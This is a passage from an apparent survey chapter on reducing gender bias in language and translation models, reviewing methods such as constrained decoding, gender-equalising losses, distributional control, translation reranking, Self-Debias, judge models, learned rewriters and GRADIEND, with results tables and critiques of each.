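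It stops when the labels meet all the limits or after 100 rounds.

Suppose the model labels 100 test photographs as cooking, 16 with a man and 84 with a woman. If *M* and *W* are the numbers of men and women, a lower limit of 28% men means that 0.28*W* − 0.72*M* must be no more than 0. Its value here is 23.5 − 11.5 = 12. The experiments used a step size of 0.1, so the penalty weight rises by 0.1 × 12, from 0 to 1.2. In the next round, the label "man" gains 1.2 points relative to "woman" in every cooking photograph, and photographs where "woman" led by less than 1.2 points switch to "man". If this produces 30 men and 70 women, the expression equals −2, the penalty weight falls to 1.0, and a few photographs switch back.

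In the experiments, calibration raised the share of men among cooks only from 16% to 20%, which removed about a quarter of the amplification and left the ratio well outside its limits. Over all activities in the test set, amplification fell by 40.5%, from 0.042 to 0.025. In a second task, identifying objects in photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, it fell by 47.5%, from 0.040 to 0.021. Accuracy hardly changed in either task. The number of activities outside their limits fell only from 149 to 102, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that meeting every limit is hard in practice.

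Even this method uses a gender lexicon, though a very short one. MS-COCO doesn't record gender, so the researchers looked for the words *man* and *woman* in the captions.

A bigger problem is that the method uses the skewed gender ratio in the training data as its target, so even if it worked perfectly, men would be only 33% of the cooks. This target is defensible for labelling photographs, provided new photographs resemble the old ones, because a model that reports more male cooks than there are is wrong. It is much less defensible for a system that writes stories or screens job applicants. The formula would accept a different target, but the researchers tested only the ratio in the training data.

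The method also needs all the test predictions at once, so it doesn't suit a service that labels photographs as they arrive. Whether it labels an ambiguous figure as a man or a woman depends on the other photographs in the batch. A developer could compute the score adjustments on one batch and reuse them, but the ratios would then hold only if later photographs were similar.

### Skew in the probabilities

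Some amplification occurs because a model has to choose one output, as when a translation system always prints the likelier pronoun. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this explains all of it by calculating gender ratios from the model's probabilities instead of its final labels. Amplification was 0.097 in the labels and 0.032 in the probabilities, so forced choices account for much of it but not all. The researchers suspect overfitting, since the model's probabilities became more extreme as it overfitted its training data.

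Their remedy, posterior regularisation, looks for the probability distribution *q* that satisfies the limits and is closest to the model's own distribution *p*. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}$$

where φ records how far each labelling pushes the ratios towards or past their limits, and λ again acts as a set of prices. Adding to a score and multiplying a probability amount to the same thing here. What changes is that the limits now apply to the expected ratio and not to a count of final labels.

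Jia and colleagues' method almost eliminated amplification in the probabilities, which went from 0.032 to −0.005. In the final labels, amplification fell by 30.9%, to 0.067, while accuracy went from 23.2% to 23.1%. The result matters for systems that use a model's probabilities as a measure of confidence. Both objections to the earlier method still apply, because Jia and colleagues also aim for the training ratio and fit the constraint weights on the test set.

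*Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that in four base models, concepts associated with women shifted the probabilities of the first word towards feminine words, and concepts associated with men shifted them towards masculine ones. This bias is therefore present before decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, although decoding may be a convenient place to limit it.

### Equal probabilities for paired words

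A stricter definition of fairness for text is that a model should find *he* and *she* equally likely. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, built this into training. At each position *t* in the text, their gender-equalising loss compares the probabilities $p_t$ that the model gives to the feminine word *f* and the masculine word *m* in each of *G* swap pairs:

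$$L^B(t) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big|\log p_t(f_i) - \log p_t(m_i)\big|$$

If *she* has a probability of 0.08 and *he* 0.02, the pair adds |log 4|, or 1.39, to the sum. If both have a probability of 0.05, the pair adds nothing. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus this loss multiplied by a weight λ. The loss compares words only within a pair, so it doesn't penalise the model for making *actor* and *actress* more likely than *congressman* and *congresswoman*.

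Qian and colleagues used a list of 223 word pairs from the image-labelling work of Zhao and colleagues. They trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, on about 8 million words and punctuation marks from the *Daily Mail*. The first measure in the table is the imbalance in how often neutral words occur near masculine and feminine words in text the model generates. The second is how unequal the probabilities of paired words are after openings such as "The doctor is a". On both measures, zero means no bias.

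| Treatment | Bias in generated text | Occupation bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 1.447 | 117.8 |
| CDA | 0.208 | 0.703 | 118.0 |
| Equalising loss (λ = 1) | 0.218 | 0.000 | 121.0 |
| Equalising loss (λ = 0.5) and CDA | 0.205 | 0.000 | 118.0 |

The training text scored 0.340 on the first measure, so the untreated model amplified the text's bias. The loss lowered the model's score below that of the training text, about as far as CDA did, without doubling the amount of text.

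The perfect score for occupation bias is less impressive than it looks, because the loss directly minimises that measure, averaged over the same 223 pairs. The loss also applies regardless of context. After "the queen said that", *she* ought to be more likely than *he*, but the model incurs the same penalty for this as it does after "the nurse said that". None of the bias tests measured whether the model could still refer to a queen as *she*. Perplexity would reflect such errors only in part, since most words in a text aren't gendered. For future work, Qian and colleagues propose a version that takes context into account. They also list the reliance on word pairs as a limitation, since words such as *pregnant* have no partner.

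### Choosing the share of women across many texts

A biography of a woman should say *she* throughout, so balance in a collection of biographies can't come from balancing each sentence. Rewarding a model for every biography of a woman doesn't work either, because the best strategy would be to write about nobody else. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, instead put the constraint on the average over everything the model writes:

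$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\phi(x) = 0.5$$

Here φ(*x*) is 1 if the text *x* is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Many distributions *p* satisfy this, and the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model *a*. The answer has almost the same form as in posterior regularisation:

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

The starting model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women. To raise that share to half, each biography of a woman has to become 12.5 times (0.926/0.074) as likely relative to the rest, which makes λ about 2.5. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so if a biography of a female chemist was twice as likely as one of a female golfer, it still is.

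The formula gives relative probabilities for complete texts but no way to generate a text word by word, so a further round of training has to produce a model that approximates it. Because the approximation is imperfect, the share of biographies about women rose only to 36.7%, short of the 50% target. When Khalifa and colleagues also required every biography to be about a scientist, 28.8% were about women and 74.7% about scientists.

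These figures also depend on how the program identifies a biography of a woman. It calculates the share of *she*, *her*, *hers* and *herself* among all the pronouns in the text. The texts in the evaluation were only 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and one that introduces "an American actress" but stops before the first pronoun has no pronouns to count. The true share of women may therefore differ from 7.4% before training and from 36.7% after it. The method needs no swap pairs, but it still relies on word lists to detect both gender and profession. The list for business and politics contains *queen*, *king*, *chairman* and *chairwoman*.

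*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to newer models, fine-tuning them towards a chosen gender ratio for each occupation, either the real one or an even split. Without this training, the four models tested matched neither target and tended to exaggerate the real imbalance.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a different pattern in stories about workers. Women were over 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men were over 80% in only 5, and the median share of men was below 20% for every model tested. This fits Gadhia and colleagues' finding that post-training made OLMo 3 write about women more often. A rule that raises the share of women would make such models less balanced. A numerical target can correct an excess of either gender, but someone has to choose the number and measure the model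 first.

### Agreement with the source in translation

In translation, the source text often determines the correct gender. If an English sentence calls a doctor *she*, a Spanish translation should use *la médica*, not *el médico*. Translation systems often get this wrong, partly because they use beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few most likely versions at each step. This tends to favor the stereotypical form.

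Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, left the translation model unchanged and altered the search in two steps:

1. The system translates the sentence normally, then searches again among versions that differ only in grammatical gender. From *el médico*, for instance, it can also reach *la médica*.
2. A second program finds the word that the English pronoun refers to. It ranks the candidates by how well the translation of that word agrees with the pronoun, and the model's own probability breaks ties.

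They tested this on WinoMT, a set of English sentences about people in various professions. The table shows how often the translation had the right gender.

| Search | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 candidates | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Gender variants only | 59.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| Reranking only | 65.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 76.4% | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| Both, 20 candidates | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

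Generating the variants doesn't help on its own, because the model still scores the same version highest. Reranking helps because the correct translation is often already among the candidates but ranked too low. Translation quality on ordinary text stayed about the same.

The method needs no new translated text, but it does need a table of gender variants for a large vocabulary in each target language, a tool that identifies grammatical gender, a coreference system and a program that matches words across the two languages. It also depends on knowing the right gender. When a sentence contains only a name, Saunders and colleagues suggest taking the gender from earlier sentences, a database or the user.

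### Google Translate's paired translations

When the source text doesn't specify gender, a system can show both feminine and masculine translations instead of choosing one. Google Translate began doing this in December 2018. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) explains that the service had previously given only one translation even when both forms were possible, and so reproduced the biases in its training examples. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) gives the same Turkish example of a doctor and a nurse as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues.

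The first version of Google Translate's feature for showing feminine and masculine translations generated the two separately. They often differed in more than gender, and the system then failed to show them. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that this happened with up to 40% of the queries that should have had two answers. The replacement translates the sentence once and checks whether a gender-neutral source has produced a gendered translation. If it has, a second model rewrites the translation for the other gender, and the system checks that nothing else has changed.

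Google trained the rewriting model on pairs of sentences it made by swapping pronouns in English text, much as in CDA. For ambiguous pronouns such as *her*, Google used a language model to pick the more natural result, because a parser would have needed labelled data in every language.

Google counts a translation as biased if it specifies a gender that the source does not. By this measure, the new system reduced bias by at least 90% in translations from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% to 95%. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

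This works well for a person typing a sentence into a website, and it doesn't require an assumption about how many doctors are women. It is less useful for a program that has to translate a long report and print one version. Johnson mentions whole documents as future work.

### Describing the bias in words

Self-Debias replaces the word list with a written description of the unwanted behaviour. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, start from the idea that a model which has learned to produce biased text has also learned what such text looks like. For gender, they run the model twice on the same input *x*, once normally and once after the sentence "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". For each possible next word *w*, they compare the two probabilities:

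$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{description},\,x)$$

A negative Δ means that the description made the word more likely, which the method takes as a sign of bias. It then reduces the word's probability:

$$\tilde p(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta(w))\;p(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Self-Debias penalises certain words instead of asking the model for unbiased text. Asking would be simpler, but language models at the time handled negation poorly. The instruction would also change the probability of every word, because a text described as not racist is likely to have something to do with race. Self-Debias keeps the relative probabilities of all the words it doesn't penalise.

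However, the method doesn't aim for an even split between *she* and *he*, so it can overcorrect. Suppose that after "the nurse said that" a model gives *she* a probability of 0.60, *he* 0.30 and everything else 0.10, and that the description changes these to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Only *she* has a negative Δ (−0.10). With λ at 10, the method multiplies the original probability of *she* by 0.37 and rescales, which leaves *she* at 0.36 and *he* at 0.48.

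On the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is ideal, Self-Debias lowered the score from 58.0 to 51.9 for the smaller BERT model, from 55.3 to 54.2 for the larger one, and from 58.4 to 54.2 for RoBERTa. But all three models got worse on the sexual orientation pairs. Schick and colleagues think this is because both sentences in a pair can be insulting, so the description of the bias fits both. In one pair, for example, the first sentence says that gay men can't be trusted and the second says that straight men can't.

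Self-Debias has been compared directly with a word list, though for toxic language and not gender bias. Each of six kinds of offensive text appeared, on average, in 39.4% of GPT-2 XL's continuations of difficult prompts. Banning 403 words cut this average to 27.2%, while Self-Debias cut it to 28.8% at a mild setting and 17.6% at the strongest. The strongest setting raised perplexity from 17.5 to 21.4, but human readers found the text no less fluent. A ban also blocks words such as *sex* even in harmless contexts.

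People still choose the description, and its wording affects the result. The model also has to be able to recognize text that fits it. When Schick and colleagues tested whether models could identify the six kinds of offensive text, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while the largest T5 model was right 87.3% of the time.

### Using a second model as a judge

Recent methods often rely on another model to define fairness. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) divides debiasing at decoding time into methods that restrict the choice of each word and methods that generate several candidates and keep the least biased. A third option is to revise finished text. *Acmite* (2026) describes one such system, Axolotl, which identifies bias in a model's first answer, proposes a remedy and has the model rewrite the answer.

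*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) compares three ways of using a judge model, which scores each proposed word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. In the first, the judge picks the best of several candidates. In the second, the judge explains what is wrong with a word, and the language model tries again. In the third, the language model checks its own word against eight written principles, and the judge only scores the result. None of the three uses a gender word list or needs access to the language model's internals.

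GPT-4o-mini's average fairness score was 0.52 without treatment on 100 English prompts, each missing one word, that covered gender and seven other kinds of bias. The score rose to 0.57 when the judge picked among candidates, 0.76 with written principles and 0.92 with explanations. Picking among candidates didn't help three small open models, because their candidates were nearly identical.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every experiment and also gave the final scores; no people rated the results. The method with explanations keeps revising until this judge accepts the output or the attempts run out, so a high score from the same judge is almost guaranteed.

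In longer text, GPT-4o-mini's score improved from 0.46 to about 0.65 over ten prompts, but the small models became much less fluent when the method intervened word by word. To save computation, Raheem added a check that triggers debiasing only if a word could reinforce a stereotype. It flagged 13% of GPT-4o-mini's words and 95.5% of Gemma 3's, so the check was useless for Gemma.

One prompt describes a new lead surgeon entering an operating room and stops before saying whom the nurses all look to. GPT-4o-mini continued with *him*, which scored 0.30, and picking among candidates at every word also gave *him*. The versions with explanations or written principles continued with *her* or *them*, and each scored 1.00. The judge scores one text at a time, so a model that made every surgeon a woman would get a perfect score. Khalifa and colleagues' constraint on the average was designed to prevent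 this failure.

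## Replacing handcrafted lists with dictionaries, learned rewriters and model-written text

Many researchers regard the handcrafted word list as the weakest part of debiasing. Such lists take work to compile and always leave words out, and swapping their entries mechanically produces sentences that nobody would write. These researchers would rather have a program learn about gender from dictionaries, human rewrites or other language models. Self-Debias, an early example, needs only a written description of the bias.

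The failures of lists are easy to find. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, applied the swap list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues to the Bias in Bios biographies and compared the results with those of a rewriting model they had trained:

| Original | Dictionary swap | Learned rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| her Masters of Architecture | his Mistresses of Architecture | his Masters of Architecture |
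| prides himself on his hands-on approach | prides himself on her hands-on approach | prides herself on her hands-on approach |

The second error is easy to fix by adding the missing words *himself* and *herself* to the list. Adding words can't fix the first, because the correct replacement depends on context. *Master* should become *mistress* in "master of the house" but not in the name of a degree.

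### Dictionary definitions as neutral meaning

*Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) uses dictionary definitions to determine what to keep in a word embedding, whereas most debiasing methods start from a list of what to remove. Kaneko and Bollegala assume that a definition gives a word's meaning without bias, and they take the definitions from WordNet, a large database of English words.

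The method turns each definition into a vector *s*, a weighted average of the vectors of its words in which rarer words count more. An encoder *E* then converts the word's original vector *w* into a debiased one. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- $J_c = \lVert w - D_c(E(w))\rVert^2$ preserves what the original vector contained. It is the reconstruction loss from their gender-preserving method, with $D_c$ as the decoder.
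- $J_d = \lVert s - D_d(E(w))\rVert^2$ brings in the definition. A second decoder has to recover *s*.
- $J_a = \left(E(\varphi)^{\top}E(w)\right)^2$ removes bias. Here φ is the part of *w* that is perpendicular to *s*, and the debiased vector should have nothing in common with it.

The third loss treats any information in a word's vector that is not in its definition as possible bias, so it covers biases that nobody has named. But it also covers most of what a model learns about a word from text, such as the fact that nurses often work nights. The first loss protects this knowledge, with a weight of 0.99998 against 0.00001 for each of the others. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that the losses have different scales, but by their figures the first still outweighs the other two by more than 20 to 1.

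The effect on gender bias was small and uneven. The last column shows the gap in scores between WinoBias sentences of the harder type that fit the stereotype and those that go against it.

| Vectors | WEAT, mathematics and arts | WEAT, science and arts | Stereotyped pair chosen in SemBias | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.85 → 0.53 | 1.18 → 0.96 | 13.4% → 12.3% | 20.2 → 18.9 |
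| GloVe | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 12.0% → 11.4% | 19.9 → 17.4 |
| fastText | 1.14 → 0.86 | 1.16 → 0.88 | 5.5% → 4.3% | 18.1 → 18.1 |

The dictionary method made both WEAT scores worse for GloVe. On another set of GloVe vectors, it lowered the score for science and arts from 1.22 to 1.05, while hard debiasing, which uses word lists, brought it to −0.11. The dictionary method applies more broadly, though. Without a list for race, it also weakened the link between African American names and unpleasant words in all three embeddings.

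The assumption about definitions fails for some of the words that most need debiasing. Several occupations still leaned strongly feminine after debiasing, and Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that their definitions are the cause. One WordNet definition of *nurse* is "a woman who is the custodian of children", and a *homemaker* is "a wife who manages a household while her husband earns the family income". The researchers compiled no gender list, but their method still depended on the dictionary writers' choices about which entries mention women.

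### Prompts that expose bias

SentenceDebias and Context-Debias both search a collection of text for sentences containing listed words, so their results depend on the collection. *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) instead searches for prompts to which a masked model such as BERT responds differently depending on gender, so it needs no such collection.

Each prompt consists of a gendered word, a few filler words and a blank. The program puts *he* and then *she* in front of the same filler and looks at the probabilities the model gives to stereotyped words such as *manager* and *receptionist* in the blank. It measures the difference between the two distributions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

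$$\text{JSD}(p_1,p_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_2\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2)$$

Suppose *manager* and *receptionist* are the only two possible words. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after *he*, and 0.2 and 0.8 after *she*, the divergence is 0.19. If the probabilities are the same after both pronouns, the divergence is 0.

The search tries 5,000 common words as filler and keeps the 100 that produce the largest divergence. It then adds each of the 5,000 words to each of those 100, keeps the best 100 results, and repeats this until the prompts are five words long. The 500 resulting prompts, 100 of each length, include "professional domestic real" and "former united choice for new". They are gibberish, but they only need to produce a divergence. In the second stage, the program fine-tunes the model to minimize the divergence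 on these prompts.

This lowered BERT's average effect size on six SEAT gender tests from 0.35 to 0.14, compared with 0.25 for CDA and 0.26 for SentenceDebias. RoBERTa's average fell from 0.67 to 0.20. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal, BERT's score fell from 57.6 to 54.9, while ALBERT's fell past the ideal, from 56.9 to 47.9. Scores on most language tasks hardly changed, though RoBERTa got worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

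The search finds only the filler automatically, while the gendered and stereotyped words still come from the lists that Kaneko and Bollegala used for Context-Debias. Guo and colleagues call the careful selection of these words crucial. They suggest that a model could one day supply the stereotyped words by completing sentences about the jobs of men and women. A follow-up, *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023), replaces single stereotyped words with phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art", but it still uses words such as *man* and *woman* to expose the bias.

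### Rewriters trained on people's examples

A model can learn to swap gender in context if it has enough examples of text before and after the change. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid 524 crowd workers to write such examples over five months. The workers marked words that indicate a person's gender, race or age and rewrote the passages to change that attribute. The dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs of passages, 70% of which change gender.

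The researchers used PANDA to fine-tune BART, a model that turns one text into another, and called the result the perturber. A user gives it a passage, a word in the passage and a new attribute, such as "man". In the test sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", the perturber changed *she* to *he* and the first *her* to *his*, but kept the last *her*, which refers to the friend. AugLy, a rule-based tool, produced "him friends cheek". The grammatical version of CDA would also have got *his* right, but it would have changed the friend's gender too, because it swaps every listed word regardless of whom it refers to.

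To see whether such rewriting makes a model fairer, Qian and colleagues applied the perturber to RoBERTa's training text and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text. As in CDS, they replaced passages instead of adding copies. One of their tests compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences that differ only in a description of a person, and counts how often the difference is significant. With 16 gigabytes of training text, the figure for gender fell from 36.1% for RoBERTa to 19.9% for FairBERTa. With 160 gigabytes it fell only from 40.6% to 35.7%, and that comparison used the published RoBERTa, not one the team had trained itself. The CrowS-Pairs gender score improved from 52.3 to 51.9 with 16 gigabytes and from 55.0 to 51.5 with 160. Accuracy on six language tasks stayed about the same.

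The perturber also provides a test, the fairscore, the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when the perturber rewrites the input. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on rewritten examples lowered its average fairscore from 4.66% to 3.23%. Because the perturber generated both the training examples and the test inputs, the fairscore can't detect bias connected with words that the perturber misses.

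PANDA still relies on word lists. A list of 785 terms, including names, helped choose the passages that the workers saw. When the perturber processes new text, the program again uses a word list to pick the word to change. A word missing from the list can still change if it refers to the same person as the picked word, but the program can't pick it.

### Rewriters trained on corrected swaps

Paying hundreds of people to rewrite text is expensive, and someone would have to repeat the work for every language. Tokpo and Calders generate the training pairs automatically:

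1. A program swaps the gendered words and names in Wikipedia text, using the word list and name pairs of Hall Maudslay and colleagues.
2. ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that someone has replaced, flags those that look out of place, such as *duchesses* in "The men are duchesses". The program blanks them out.
3. BART fills each blank with something more plausible.
4. A classifier predicts the gender of the new text, and the program discards the text if its gender hasn't changed.

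A second copy of BART then learns to turn each original into its corrected counterpart. During training, another gender classifier adds a penalty when the output keeps the original gender. This classifier takes as input BART's scores for all possible words at each position, because gradients can't pass through the choice of a single word.

A rewriter trained on the swaps without the correction steps scored 66% on a measure of how completely it changed the gender of the biographies, compared with 99% for the full method.

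The learned rewriter's gain in fairness over dictionary swapping was much less impressive. The researchers skewed the biographies to link gender and occupation more strongly. A classifier trained on the skewed text had a gap of 0.105 between the genders' true positive rates. Dictionary swapping with name pairs reduced this to 0.045, and the learned rewriter to 0.043. On a set of online comments, where the task was to detect toxicity, dictionary swapping did better, with a gap of 0.021 against the rewriter's 0.039. Evidently a classifier can learn to disregard gender even from clumsy sentences, such as those containing "Mistress of Architecture", but such sentences should matter more for a model that learns to write from them.

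Learned rewriting also changes things that have nothing to do with gender. In one of the comments, the rewriter changed "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article". In one of the biographies, a woman has a Bachelor of Science and a Bachelor of Nursing. When the dictionary swap made her a man, it changed the degrees to "Spinster of Science" and "Spinster of Nursing". The rewriter kept the Bachelor of Science but changed the other degree to a Master of Nursing. Anyone checking the text would notice "Spinster of Nursing", but "Master of Nursing" looks normal unless it is compared with the original. If the rewriter made such upgrades mostly for men, it would add a new gender difference to the data.

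### A list grown from one pair

Tokpo and Calders (2024) designed *FairFlow* to remove the handmade list from the first of these steps. The user supplies only one pair of words, such as *she* and *he*, and the program finds the other pairs.

It first collects BERT's vectors for *she* and *he* in many Wikipedia sentences and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then adds to the list any other word that the classifier confidently assigns to one gender in at least one sentence. To find a word's partner, it uses an invertible network *T* to convert the word's vector into one whose first *k* numbers carry the gender information. It replaces those numbers with the average for the other gender and runs the network backwards to get a vector for the partner. The partner can differ from sentence to sentence, so it keeps the most frequent one. It still takes name pairs from Hall Maudslay and colleagues.

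The list it produced has many sensible pairs, such as *heiress*–*heir*, *soprano*–*tenor* and *himself*–*herself*. But it also turns *Jesus* into *Mary* and *human* into *female*, treating *human* as male by default.

It also pairs *beautiful* with *handsome*, which makes the swapped text sound more natural ("the most handsome boys" rather than "the most beautiful boys"). But swapping works only if the words around the gendered ones stay the same. If *beautiful* becomes *handsome* whenever a woman becomes a man, the swapped text never describes a man as beautiful, and beauty remains associated with women. The pair *manager*–*manageress*, which appears on the handmade lists, has the same problem.

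The researchers compared the grown list with the existing one, using the same correction steps for both. The gaps are differences in true positive rate between the genders.

| Training text | Perplexity, biographies | Gap, biographies | Gap, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| Dictionary swap | 43.5 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| FairFlow with the existing list | 42.8 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
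| FairFlow with the grown list | 39.9 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

The version using the handmade list reduced bias most on both datasets. The automatically grown list did about as well as a plain dictionary swap on the biographies but worse on the comments, where the test set had only about 1,000 texts. Tokpo and Calders conclude that automation sacrifices little, which is fair for the biographies. The approach is more attractive where no handmade list exists. Given the pair *Catholic* and *Muslim*, FairFlow rewrote a conversion to Roman Catholicism as a conversion to Sunni Islam.

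### Enriching swapped sentences with a larger model

Context-CDA, a method by Parihar and colleagues, keeps the word swap unchanged and improves the sentences afterwards. It first swaps gendered words in a collection of news commentary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model, then rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context. Finally, a filter removes the sentences that are hardest for the model being debiased to interpret.

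The filter uses semantic entropy. The program samples several rephrasings of a sentence *x* and sorts them into groups $C_1, C_2, \dots$ whose members imply one another. It then averages over the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_j \mid x)$$

If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. Two equally likely meanings give an entropy of 0.69. The program drops the 30% of sentences with the highest entropy and fine-tunes the model on the others.

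| Model | Treatment | StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT | CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
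| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain CDA is in language modelling. Plain CDA lowered BERT's language modelling score by more than 11 points and Context-CDA lowered it by only about one, while their stereotype scores differed by less than a point. The two methods did equally well on Bias in Bios. The researchers chose the 30% cut-off by comparing it with 20% and 40% on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the same benchmarks they report, so the results may be slightly inflated.

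The filter does not check whether a sentence is true or whether the larger model has changed its meaning. When Tokpo and Calders used the same Llama model to rewrite text, it turned a winner of Miss Earth into a winner of "Mister Hero".

Context-CDA also starts from an old list, the gendered words that Zhao and colleagues compiled in 2018 for gender-neutral GloVe. The researchers used about 200 words from the same source to check whether GPT-2's predictions had become more balanced. Both the debiasing and this check would miss any gendered word that is not in that source.

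### Where the lists went

The clearest case of a list that moved out of sight is a method that edits a model's weights directly. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, work with gradients, which show how training on an example would change each weight in a model. They take a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could" and compute one gradient for the answer *she*, $\nabla_{+}$, and one for *he*, $\nabla_{-}$. The difference between them isolates what the model would have to change about gender. A small network compresses the first gradient to a single number *h* and learns to predict the difference from it:

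$$h = \tanh(W_e^{\top}\nabla_{+} + b_e), \qquad hW_d + b_d \approx \nabla_{+} - \nabla_{-}$$

The researchers then choose a value of *h*, multiply the predicted difference by a step size α and add the result to the model's weights. The edit is permanent and uses no swap list.

The researchers used word lists to build the training data. They started with 133,910 names from government records and kept the 1,697 most common. They removed 67 that both genders use and another 232, identified by hand, that have a second meaning, such as *April*, *Florence* and *Christian*, which left 1,398. So that only the name revealed the person's gender, they discarded every sentence containing one of 2,421 gendered nouns.

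This care seems to have helped GRADIEND reduce gender bias. In a ranking of methods by two bias measures, where 1 is best, GRADIEND alone scored 0.46 for gender. Combined with INLP it scored 0.88, the highest score, while untreated models scored 0.17. GRADIEND did less well for race and religion, and the researchers think this is partly because they controlled that data less carefully. They recommend strong controls for anyone editing a model this way. Their results support using better word lists, even though the method appears to do without them.

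The table shows what remains of the list in each method.

| Method | Gender list still in use | What decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary-based debiasing (Kaneko and Bollegala) | None | WordNet definitions |
| Auto-Debias (Guo and colleagues) | Gendered and stereotyped words | The model's own predictions |
| Perturber (Qian and colleagues) | 785 demographic terms, including names | Crowd workers' rewrites |
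| Model-based generator (Tokpo and Calders) | Swap pairs and name pairs, for the training data | ELECTRA, BART and a gender classifier |
| FairFlow (Tokpo and Calders) | One pair, plus name pairs | BERT's vectors, ELECTRA and BART |
| Context-CDA (Parihar and colleagues) | Swap words from 2018 | Llama 3 and the model to be debiased |
| GRADIEND (Drechsel and Herbold) | 1,398 names, 2,421 gendered nouns | BERT and GPT-4o |

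Only dictionary-based debiasing removes the word list completely, and it had little effect on gender. The perturber, the model-based generator and GRADIEND moved much of the list into training data, much as concept erasure relies on gender labels. The advantage is that a model can generalise from an incomplete list. For example, Tokpo and Calders's generator changed a boy's name from *Mark* to *Helen*, whereas the dictionary swap had left it unchanged. But mistakes in training data, like mistakes in gender labels, are harder to spot than mistakes in a word list.

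### When another model decides

FairFlow, Context-CDA and parts of the other methods use a second model for decisions once made with a word list, and that model has its own biases. In GRADIEND, for example, Drechsel and Herbold filtered the sentences by word list, then had BERT predict the missing pronoun in each one with 100 different names. To remove noise, they kept a sentence only if BERT's top choice matched the name every time, which reduced 83,772 sentences to 27,031. But a sentence so stereotyped that BERT predicts *she* even after a man's name also fails this test, so the filter may discard some of the sentences in which the bias is strongest. They also chose the settings for the final edit using 500 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o.

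Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, measured how strongly such models favor masculine pronouns. The models and people completed sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" with *him* or *her*. The masculine share was 54% for people, 72% for GPT-4o and 80% for an earlier version of ChatGPT. On WinoBias, it was 49% for people and 66% for GPT-4o.

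A model's tendency to choose *him* doesn't matter much if the program specifies which gender to write, as in Context-CDA, which swaps the gendered words first. It matters more when the model is used to detect words that look out of place. ELECTRA was trained on ordinary text, in which some combinations of gender and occupation are rare, so the correction step may replace a correct but unusual word with a stereotypical one. Newer models may favor female words instead, as OLMo 3 did when post-training made it write about women more often, so a check on one model is weak evidence about its successor.

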